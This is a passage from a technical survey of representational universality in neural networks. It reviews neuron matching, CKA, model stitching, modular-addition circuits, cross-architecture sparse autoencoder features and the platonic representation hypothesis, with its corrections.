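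A neuron with no match in another network may still detect a feature that the other network represents. One network might spread its detection of faces over six neurons and another over five, so pairing them one-to-one would leave one neuron unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron's activity in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, where an average of 4.7 and 2.5 neurons, respectively, were enough for a prediction. From the third layer on, it worked badly even without the penalty, with prediction errors between 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 when the penalty was strong enough to ruin the predictions. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper layers really differed or whether their method had failed to find the right weights.

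Li and colleagues also sorted the neurons of both networks into clusters by their correlations, which allows many-to-many matches. One cluster contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. They concluded that networks reliably learn some features but not others. In their view, small groups of neurons in different networks cover the same low-dimensional spaces but divide those spaces among individual neurons differently.

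Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned this idea about groups into a precise definition. Two groups of neurons, one from each network, match if a weighted sum of neurons in the other group can reproduce every neuron's activations to within a set tolerance. The largest possible match is easy to find:

1. Start with all the neurons in the layer, from both networks.
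2. Remove any neuron that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce within the tolerance.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The similarity of the two layers is the share of neurons that survive. Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, using two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Few neurons survived in most convolutional layers, and almost none did in deep networks. Similarity was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, but Wang and colleagues did not consider this much of a success. They argued that layers near the input must be similar because they receive the same images and each filter has few weights, and that layers near the output must be similar because accurate networks give similar answers. Even in these layers, they found very few matches between single neurons or small groups.

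This seems to contradict the 2015 results, in which 83% of first-layer neurons had a partner above 0.5. Most of the conflict probably arises because the test is so strict. If two neurons have a correlation of $r$ and their averages are set to zero, the best rescaling of one misses the other by a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of its size. At a correlation of 0.5, it misses by 0.87. A tolerance of 0.5 would require a correlation of at least 0.87. The removal procedure makes the test stricter still, because every neuron it removes leaves fewer with which to reproduce the rest. Wang and colleagues left open whether their networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was the wrong way to compare them.

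*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) tested whether the neurons of two networks match better when the layers are wider. It compared pairs of ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, at up to 32 times the usual width, by pairing their neurons to match as closely as possible and scoring the match. The score hardly changed with width. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks also matched each other less well than two networks with random, untrained weights. This second result counts more heavily against universality, because it means that training usually makes the neurons of two networks less alike on this measure.

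An earlier result had suggested that wide networks are near copies of each other, apart from the order of their neurons. After reordering the neurons in two wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, researchers could average the networks' weights and get a network that still classified well. Brown and colleagues found that averaging improves with width even without reordering, and that averaging a trained network with a random one also does less damage at greater widths. They suggest that wide networks tolerate noise better, and that the second network's weights act as noise.

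The choice of individual neurons matters, because a random rotation of a layer does not work as well as the neurons found by training. Brown and colleagues took a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze the result and retrained everything after it. The later layers could not make up for the rotation. When the researchers did this to successive layers, accuracy fell about as far as if those layers had never been trained. Still, many choices of neurons work well, and different training runs produce different ones. Copying the first two blocks of one network into another and freezing them before training the rest from a new initialization made the later neurons match much better.

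Results for language models are similar. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The copies differed only in their random seed. The researchers chose this case to get a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect from networks that differ more. They correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they took each neuron's best correlation with another copy and subtracted its best correlation with random mixtures of that copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average excess over this baseline was more than 0.5.

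In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another language model, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the neurons that pass it also differ from the rest in other ways. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single thing. Most also have a clear interpretation. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, another fires in medical texts, and a third lowers the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050. A neuron with a close match in one of the other copies usually had one in all of them.

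Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of the small model through training. At the same threshold, the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. The final share was 11.33% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6, so the figure depends a good deal on the threshold chosen. More than 80% of the universal neurons remained universal at the later checkpoints.

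Nandan and colleagues also set the output of neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Zeroing all the others, about 94% of the total, reportedly had very little effect. That result is hard to believe and needs an independent check. If it holds up, the universal neurons matter far more than their small number suggests.

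### The geometry of whole layers

Standard networks look much more alike by CKA, which ignores how a layer divides its information among neurons. Kornblith and colleagues used ten copies of a network to show that a layer's closest counterpart in another copy is nearly always the layer at the same depth. When they compared shallow networks with deeper ones, the deeper network's extra layers fell between those that matched the shallow network's layers, as if it went through the same stages in smaller steps. They also found corresponding layers in networks with and without residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it.

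Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes instead of ten. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later ones were not. Untrained networks had much lower similarity scores, so the architecture alone does not explain the similarity of the early layers.

To measure how much two networks share at each layer, Kornblith and colleagues took the principal components of one network and checked whether the second network arranged the images in the same way along them. The arrangements matched along the largest components but not along the rest. The penultimate layer has 64 neurons, but the shared part had only about ten dimensions, close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10, which is ten.

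That number suggests that penultimate layers are so similar because of neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Towards the end of training, the penultimate layer's activations for images in the same class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages end up at equal distances from one another. With ten classes, this arrangement spans nine dimensions. If two networks collapsed completely, each would map all the images in a class to a single point, with the points for different classes equally far apart, and the networks' CKA on those images would be exactly 1. The labels alone would determine this geometry, so the CKA would be 1 even if the two networks recognized the classes by entirely different features.

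Real networks do not collapse completely, especially on images they were not trained on, so the labels cannot account for all of the similarity between networks. They also cannot account for similarity in the early layers, which are far from the output. But at the penultimate layer, a high similarity score for two networks trained on the same labels partly reflects the fact that both learned the task. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues said in 2018 about layers close to the output.

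Kornblith's results also help answer the question the 2018 study left open. Subspace matching weights every neuron equally, whereas the largest principal components dominate CKA, so both results can be true of the same pair of networks.

### Stitching

A similarity score is computed from activations and doesn't show whether one network could use the other's representation. Stitching tests this directly.

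1. Choose a layer. Keep the first network up to that layer and the second network from the next layer on, and freeze the weights of both parts.
2. Put a small trainable layer between them, usually one that can only form weighted sums.
3. Train this stitching layer, and nothing else, on the original task.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combined network with that of the originals.

If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the originals, the second network can use what the first one computes after a simple translation. Csiszárik and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that a single stitching layer of this kind could join convolutional networks with the same architecture but different initializations, with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*,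 got a similar result, which Gurnee and colleagues summarize as stitching with minimal loss. According to Simon and colleagues, stitching experiments have found compatible representations even in networks with different training objectives, one learning from labels and the other from unlabelled images. They also cite 2015 work by Lenc and Vedaldi that found similar representations in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of scenes.

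One clear advantage of stitching over CKA is that the stitching layer can drop variation in the first network's activations that the second network doesn't use, so this variation doesn't lower the measured similarity. A rare but important direction counts according to how much it contributes to accuracy, even if its variance is small.

But the translation can also hide differences between the networks. The stitching layer can rotate, stretch and recombine the activations freely, so success means only that the information was there in a form that weighted sums could extract. A stitching layer placed before the nonlinearity could even undo the random rotations that retraining could not repair in the 2023 study. Success also doesn't show whether the first network has features that the second doesn't use. A representation with many additional features would stitch just as well as one without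 them, which is why the two directions of stitching can give different results.

Early layers are a particularly weak test. Brown and colleagues cite Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak for the finding that one can replace the early layers of a vision network with random features without significant loss. If later layers can work with random features, their ability to work with another network's early layers is little evidence of what that network has learned.

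A more basic limit is that stitching is judged by accuracy on ordinary photographs. Suppose again that one network recognizes dogs by their fur and another by their ears. The stitching layer could feed the fur signal into the place where the second network normally receives an ear signal, and the combined network would still classify most photographs of dogs correctly. Stitching therefore shows that two representations are compatible for a given task and set of inputs, but not that they detect the same things.

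### Circuits for modular addition

Researchers can establish what a network computes only by reverse-engineering it completely, which so far has worked mainly for very small networks trained on mathematical tasks. The most common task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$. With $p=12$, this is clock arithmetic, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network receives the numbers only as arbitrary symbols and must learn from examples how they are related.

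*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two ways in which trained networks solve the task. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The number $a$ goes to the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ sets how many times the full sequence of numbers winds around the circle. The network represents this angle with activations that store $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.

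The Clock algorithm adds the angles. This requires the network to multiply activations, as in the standard identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and its counterpart for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. On a clock face with $k=1$, ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and five hours are 150 degrees. The sum is 450 degrees, which is the same as 90, or three o'clock.

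The Pizza algorithm does not add the angles. It averages the two points on the circle, which needs no multiplication of one input by the other:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half of $w(a+b)$. For ten and five, that angle is 225 degrees. To get the answer, the network has to double it, which again gives 450, or three o'clock. Absolute values do the doubling approximately. If $\theta$ stands for $w(a+b)$, then $|\cos(\theta/2)| - |\sin(\theta/2)|$ has its peaks and zeros in the same places as $\cos\theta$. A layer that replaces negative sums with zero can easily produce absolute values, since $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$. The score for each answer is then approximately

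$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The additional factor gives the Pizza algorithm a weakness that the Clock algorithm doesn't have. When $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other on the circle, like ten and four on a clock face, their average is the centre, which has no direction, and every answer gets a score of zero. So the network has to place the numbers on several circles with different values of $k$. If $p$ is prime, two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle will not be nearly opposite on another, and the sum of the scores gives the right answer.

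Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture and settings. Networks with ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that lets it combine information from different positions, tended to learn the Clock, because attention can multiply activations. Networks whose attention was fixed so that it only averaged the two inputs learned the Pizza. Some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. Networks trained on the same task and examples can therefore learn different circuits, contrary to the strictest version of the universality hypothesis.

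The Clock and the Pizza can also be described as the same algorithm. Their scores differ only in a factor that depends on $a-b$. This factor is always 1 in the Clock and varies between 0 and 1 in the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the solutions earlier work had treated as distinct are instances of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Roughly, each value of $k$ narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several values together leave only one. Both descriptions are accurate, because the networks perform different operations on their activations but those operations achieve the same thing.

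In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider class of tasks that includes modular addition. These tasks are based on groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which any two combine to give another operation in the set. One example is the set of ways to reorder five objects, where one reordering followed by another is itself a reordering. Every group has a list of basic ways to encode its operations as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. For modular addition, the basic encodings are rotations, one for each value of $k$, counting rotations that differ only in direction as the same. The study found that small networks trained on such a task learn some of these encodings, use them to combine the two inputs, and read off the result.

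In this account, the list of encodings available to networks is universal because the mathematics of the group fixes it, but networks trained from different seeds learned different encodings from the list, and in different orders. Gurnee and colleagues repeat the study's own verdict of "mixed evidence", which seems fair. A researcher who knew the list would know which encodings to look for in a new network, but would have to examine the network to find out which ones it had learned.

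It is less clear how far such results extend to networks that classify photographs or predict text. Modular addition has an exact solution, and mathematicians knew about the relevant structures long before anyone trained a network on the task. There is no comparable list of known structures for the features of photographs.

### Features and circuits across language models

The polysemantic neurons described earlier are a problem for any comparison of neurons in larger networks, because two networks can contain the same features in different mixtures. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the directions that sparse autoencoders find instead of the neurons. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare two language models with different architectures, both trained on the same collection of text. Pythia-160M is a transformer, which uses attention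 to access all the earlier tokens. Mamba-130M has no attention and instead keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, which it updates at every token.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.681, compared with 0.291 for neurons. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

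What makes the study valuable is that it measured how high the number could have been. Its comparisons differ in how much changes between the two sides:

| What differs between the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the training of the autoencoder, on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Also the seed of the language model, with the same architecture | 0.725 |
| Also the architecture, Pythia against Mamba | 0.681 |
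| Random autoencoder features as a baseline | below about 0.2 |

Changing the architecture lowered the score by only 0.044 more than a new seed did. The largest drop, from a perfect score of 1 to 0.806, comes from the autoencoder, not from any difference between models. The 0.044 figure may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba's 24 layers gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidate matches as a second Pythia would have. Still, for over 60% of the features, the best correlation with Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation with the second Pythia.

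The simplest features matched best, such as those that respond to a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Features that respond to a theme across varied contexts matched less well. The other model may still have had the theme, because two features for the same theme correlate only moderately if they respond most strongly to different examples of it. Features whose best correlation was under about 0.2 mostly made no sense to a reader. Because a low correlation might mean a missing feature, a complex one or noise, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one of the architectures.

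The method also assumes that an autoencoder finds the features a model really has, and an average correlation of 0.806 between two autoencoders trained on the same model is too low to confirm this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported a more pessimistic result. When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between different seeds. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an average correlation includes partial matches, while a share of matched features depends on a cutoff. Paulo and Belrose also found that stability varied with the type of autoencoder, and Wang's main experiment did not use TopK, their least stable type. But if the same activations can yield such different lists of features, then a list from one autoencoder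 is not a full inventory of what a model represents, and differences between two models' lists don't establish that the models themselves differ.

Wang and colleagues then compared the circuit that language models use to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the model will predict "Potter", and it can do the same with invented names it never saw in training. In transformers, an induction circuit of two attention heads does this. The first head adds to each position some information about the previous token, so the position of "Potter" also contains information about "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the second head finds a position with that information and copies the token there.

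Mamba has no attention heads, so it cannot contain this exact circuit. To find what it uses instead, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a text with the pattern and on a version with one token swapped. They transferred activations from the second run to the first along one path at a time and measured how much the score of the correct token fell. The state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. Just before that state, a small convolution mixes each token with the few before it, which combines the information about "Harry" and "Potter". The state then carries this information forward until "Harry" appears again.

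Both models combine neighbouring tokens, store the pair, and retrieve it by its first member, but they use different components to do this. Mamba also writes the pair into its state one position later than it needs to, at the token after "Potter", and Wang and colleagues don't know why. Their comparison of the circuits was qualitative and covers only one fairly simple behaviour, but it is some of the better evidence for universality above the level of features because the two architectures share so few components.

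### Coarse and fine comparisons

These studies tend to find more universality when they make coarser comparisons. Only about 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium recur across random seeds, while 83% of neurons in AlexNet's first layer do, by a looser criterion. In language models, directions found by autoencoders match better than neurons do. Whole layers have similar broad geometry, and stitched networks work nearly as well as the originals. Circuits show the same pattern, since networks can implement the same algorithm with different operations.

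If the neurons in two layers match exactly, the layers must also share a geometry and stitch together without loss, but the reverse need not hold. This rule is less reliable for approximate matches. Subspace matching ignores more kinds of difference than CKA does, yet it finds far less similarity because it requires a close match in every direction, while a few strong shared directions are enough for a high CKA. A measure can be lenient because it ignores many kinds of difference or because it effectively compares only part of a layer, and the second explains much of the high similarity scores for standard networks.

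Simon and colleagues see a general trend towards similarity across networks, but add that its extent is not fully known and that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure. For standard networks, the evidence supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which separately trained networks share the main directions of their layers, many simple features, and sometimes algorithms. The evidence does not support the claim that they are highly similar throughout. Most of these comparisons also cannot show whether two networks with matching layers rely on the same properties of the input.

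## Do larger and more broadly trained networks become more alike?

Most of the networks in these comparisons were small by current standards, and those compared with each other had usually learned from the same data. If similarity grows with network size and the variety of training data, low scores for small classifiers may not predict how similar larger networks are. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity does grow in this way, even between networks that learn from different kinds of data.

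### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues treat photographs and text as partial records of the same world. They think networks that model either kind of record well enough should end up with "a shared statistical model of reality."

The platonic hypothesis goes beyond the original universality hypothesis because it allows the data, the task and even the modality (images or text, for example) to differ. It also predicts a trend, so it can be true even if present-day networks aren't very similar. But it claims less in another way, because it concerns only the geometry of representations, not neurons or circuits.

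A language model cannot take a photograph as input, so Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia together with their captions. For each image, they found the $k$ other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many items appeared in both lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{S}_i^{\text{image}} \cap \mathcal{S}_i^{\text{text}}|}{k}$$

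This differs from the Jaccard similarity described earlier only in dividing by $k$ instead of by the size of the union. With $k=10$, five shared neighbours score 0.5 instead of 0.33.

Huh and colleagues first used photographs of places to compare 78 vision models, which differed in architecture, training data and objective. They grouped the models by how well each transferred to a varied set of visual tasks, and found that models in the best groups were more like one another than those in the weakest.

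Comparing images with text showed a similar trend. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. Agreement was higher for CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, but fell when these models were trained further on ImageNet classification.

However, the highest agreement was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an image's ten neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on roughly a thousand pairs, so the agreement is more than chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from perfect agreement is noise or a substantial difference. Short captions account for some of it, since agreement rose with more detailed descriptions of the same images.

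Huh and colleagues cite other evidence of compatibility across modalities. In 2022, Merullo and others connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear layer and got good results at captioning images and answering questions about them. This is stitching across modalities, and it has the same limits as stitching within one.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for the trend. One is that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. A representation that works for a thousand tasks also works for any ten of them, but many representations that work for those ten fail on the others. Jones and colleagues' modified hypothesis also relies on a constraint that narrows the options, in their case robustness.

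Another reason is capacity. If a task has a best representation, two small networks may miss it in different ways, while two large networks can both get close to it. But a large network can also fit the same data in many more ways, which could make networks less alike. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third reason, a bias toward simple solutions. They propose that deep networks' tendency to find simple fits, even without an explicit penalty for complexity, gets stronger with size.

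The argument from capacity depends heavily on networks preferring simple solutions. Without that preference, it's unclear why extra capacity should lead two networks to the same solution, and even with it, different architectures may favour different solutions. The argument from tasks also has a gap, because a smaller set of solutions can still contain very different ones. The experiments cannot separate the three explanations, because they used existing models that differed in size, data and objective all at once.

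The paper also gives a mathematical argument for what the networks might converge on. Suppose that the world is a series of discrete events, and that each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under some further conditions, the ideal contrastive learner represents any two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ so that

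$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The left side is the dot product of the two representations. The fraction on the right compares how often the observations occur together with how often they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. Pictures and sentences correspond one-to-one with events, so these probabilities are the same for both. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences would therefore have the same table of similarities, apart from the constant.

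In a small test, Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images, and others from language models. The layouts were roughly the same and resembled the way people perceive colours.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations do not correspond one-to-one with events. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to show in a photograph. They suggest that a more careful version of the hypothesis would limit the expected similarity to the information the two sources share. They also exclude systems built for one narrow purpose, for which a shortcut may work better than a model of reality.

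Later work questions what the trend means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. It also argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain all of the similarity, because representations also depend on the inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures do not establish what those structures represent. Without a way to determine that, proponents of the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of the world. The earlier problem with dogs' fur and ears is a specific case of this.

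### A correction for width and depth

Huh and colleagues chose a nearest-neighbour measure partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They considered CKA too strict, since the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The nearest-neighbour trend also became less clear as they enlarged the neighbourhoods. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the evidence for convergence depends on the choice of measure, and that raw scores can rise with model size even when there is no similarity.

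One cause is width, since the upward bias in CKA described earlier grows with the number of neurons per input. The comparisons of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues repeated had up to 8 neurons per input. At that ratio, two layers of pure noise would have an expected CKA of about 0.89, though the bias is usually smaller for real activations.

Depth also raises scores, for a different reason. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be larger than the highest of 144. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so both problems push their scores up.

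Gröger and colleagues correct for this by finding out how high the score would be if the inputs had nothing to do with each other:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that each caption now goes with the wrong image. Use the same order for all of that model's layers.
3. Compute all the similarities again and record the new highest score.
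4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. In tests on synthetic data, Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles.
5. Sort the original score together with the shuffled ones and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$.
6. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

For example, with a threshold of 0.40, an original score of 0.55 becomes 0.25 and an original score of 0.35 becomes 0. Shuffling removes the correspondence between inputs but leaves each model's width, depth and activations unchanged, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. Step 3 has to include the search for the highest score. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, the scores of unrelated models still rose with depth.

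Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, compared on 1,024 captioned images, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of overlap depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the layers.

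Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global measures largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 remains, but they see no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. Better models increasingly have the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours do not match. A local version of CKA that takes these distances into account showed no similarity after the correction. Video models gave similar results, although neighbour overlap increased with the language model's ability only for the two largest video models.

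Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which states that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. They describe it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods. The main result from Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap, so it still holds. Their stronger conclusion, that models represent the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways, has much less support.

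A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), also used corrected scores to compare 204 pairs of models, but it differs on what converges. Its results suggest that some global structure does, but not precise geometry. Larger vision models generally showed stronger local and global agreement when the similarities between inputs had to match only loosely. The global measure concerns how the inputs link up across the whole set. As the required match became stricter, agreement weakened at both scales, and in the strictest tests fewer pairs showed significant global agreement than local agreement.

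These corrections matter most when a study compares models of different sizes and picks the best layers afterwards. Comparing only penultimate layers avoids the depth problem, but layer width can still affect the CKA scores.

### Which dimensions do vision models share?

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what different networks' representations have in common, which a neighbour score does not show. They broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts that people could look at.

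1. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects through each model and recorded the penultimate layer.
2. From these activations, they computed how similar the model's representations of every two photographs were.
3. They approximated this table of similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension gives each photograph a weight of zero or more, and might, for instance, give high weights to animals. The similarity of two photographs is roughly the sum, over all dimensions, of the products of their weights.
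4. For every two models, they paired the dimensions one-to-one to get the best overall match, and scored each pair by the square of the cosine similarity between their weights.
5. They averaged each dimension's scores over the other 161 models and used shuffled photographs to correct for chance.

Each of 8,100 dimensions received a universality score, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that every other model has the same dimension. The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed only up to about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the achievable score. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom, so the shared dimensions come from training, not from the photographs or the architecture alone.

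To learn what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. People found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs showed the same kind of object or concept, sometimes with a similar appearance as well. Dimensions based only on appearance, such as colour or texture, did not become more common as universality increased.

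The recurring features in *Zoom In*, such as curves, are much simpler, but they come from early layers, while Mahner and colleagues mainly studied the penultimate layer. When they repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, the universal dimensions were again easier to interpret than the others, but they were less related to kinds of objects in layers closer to the input.

The universal dimensions do not dominate a model's representation. Removing a universal dimension changed the table of similarities about as much as removing a dimension specific to that model, and the correlation between universality and importance was only 0.01. The models therefore share a set of object categories but also have a good deal of structure that differs between them and that people mostly cannot interpret.

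### Size, accuracy and breadth of training

Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's average universality and either its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). These results differ from the trend that Huh and colleagues reported for vision models, but the two studies measured different things. Huh and colleagues ranked models by how well they transferred to many visual tasks, whereas ImageNet accuracy measures performance on one. Huh and colleagues also measured neighbour overlap, which does not show how many separate dimensions two models share.

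Breadth of training is a more promising explanation than size, at least when the training is very narrow. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Groups of similar tasks had average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median for all models. Object classification produced the most universal dimensions and noise removal the least universal. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks with the same design trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

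Six models trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, were no more universal than six matching models trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Architecture had no significant effect on universality among 64 models trained on ImageNet classification. Some other comparisons included too few networks to rule out an effect. For example, self-supervised networks that learned by contrasting images had higher universality scores than those trained with other self-supervised methods. The difference was large, but with only ten networks it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

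Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but universality was associated with similarity to biological vision. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects (a correlation of 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects a person would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.76). Using only the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted the person's choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

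Mahner and colleagues cite *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) as evidence that the structure shared across networks matches responses in the human visual cortex more closely than the structure specific to one network does. Bonner is also part of Mahner's team.

One explanation is that brains and networks both adapt to the same visual world. Another is that people build networks for tasks they find useful and then test them on photographs of everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their choice of models and images. They also found that further training on human similarity judgments made eight of nine models more universal, so training can deliberately increase what a model shares with others. However, the objectives they list for the 162 models do not include adversarial training, and they did not test whether robustness has a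 similar effect.

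## What did the 2022 study find when it isolated the features networks use?

Two networks can look alike on ordinary photographs even if they rely on different features, as in the earlier example of dogs' fur and ears. In 2022 Jones and colleagues argued that comparing networks on such photographs makes them look much more alike than they are, and proposed a way to compare networks on only the features that one of them uses.

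### Ears and tails

Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, explains the problem with two imaginary neurons. One network has a neuron that fires when an image contains cat ears, and another has a neuron that fires when an image contains a cat's tail. If both networks process the same four photographs, two of cats and two of other things, both neurons have the activations (1, 1, 0, 0).

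When each layer has only one neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons. Here the correlation is 1, so CKA is also 1. The other measures described earlier would also show no difference, because the two lists of activations are identical. More photographs would help only if some showed a cat with its ears or tail out of view. The correction by Cui and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because it deals with similar pixels in different images, and the ears and tail are in the same image.

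Now suppose that someone could make images with cat ears but no other part of a cat. The first two images have cat ears on some other animal, and the last two have no cat ears. The ear neuron again gives (1, 1, 0, 0). The tail neuron should stay silent, but say that the first pair of ears ended up on a lemur, whose tail is enough like a cat's to set it off. It then gives (1, 0, 0, 0). After subtracting each neuron's mean, the activations are

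$$x = \left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12\right), \qquad y = \left(\tfrac34,\ -\tfrac14,\ -\tfrac14,\ -\tfrac14\right)$$

and the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{(x\cdot y)^2}{(x \cdot x)(y \cdot y)} = \frac{0.25}{1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$

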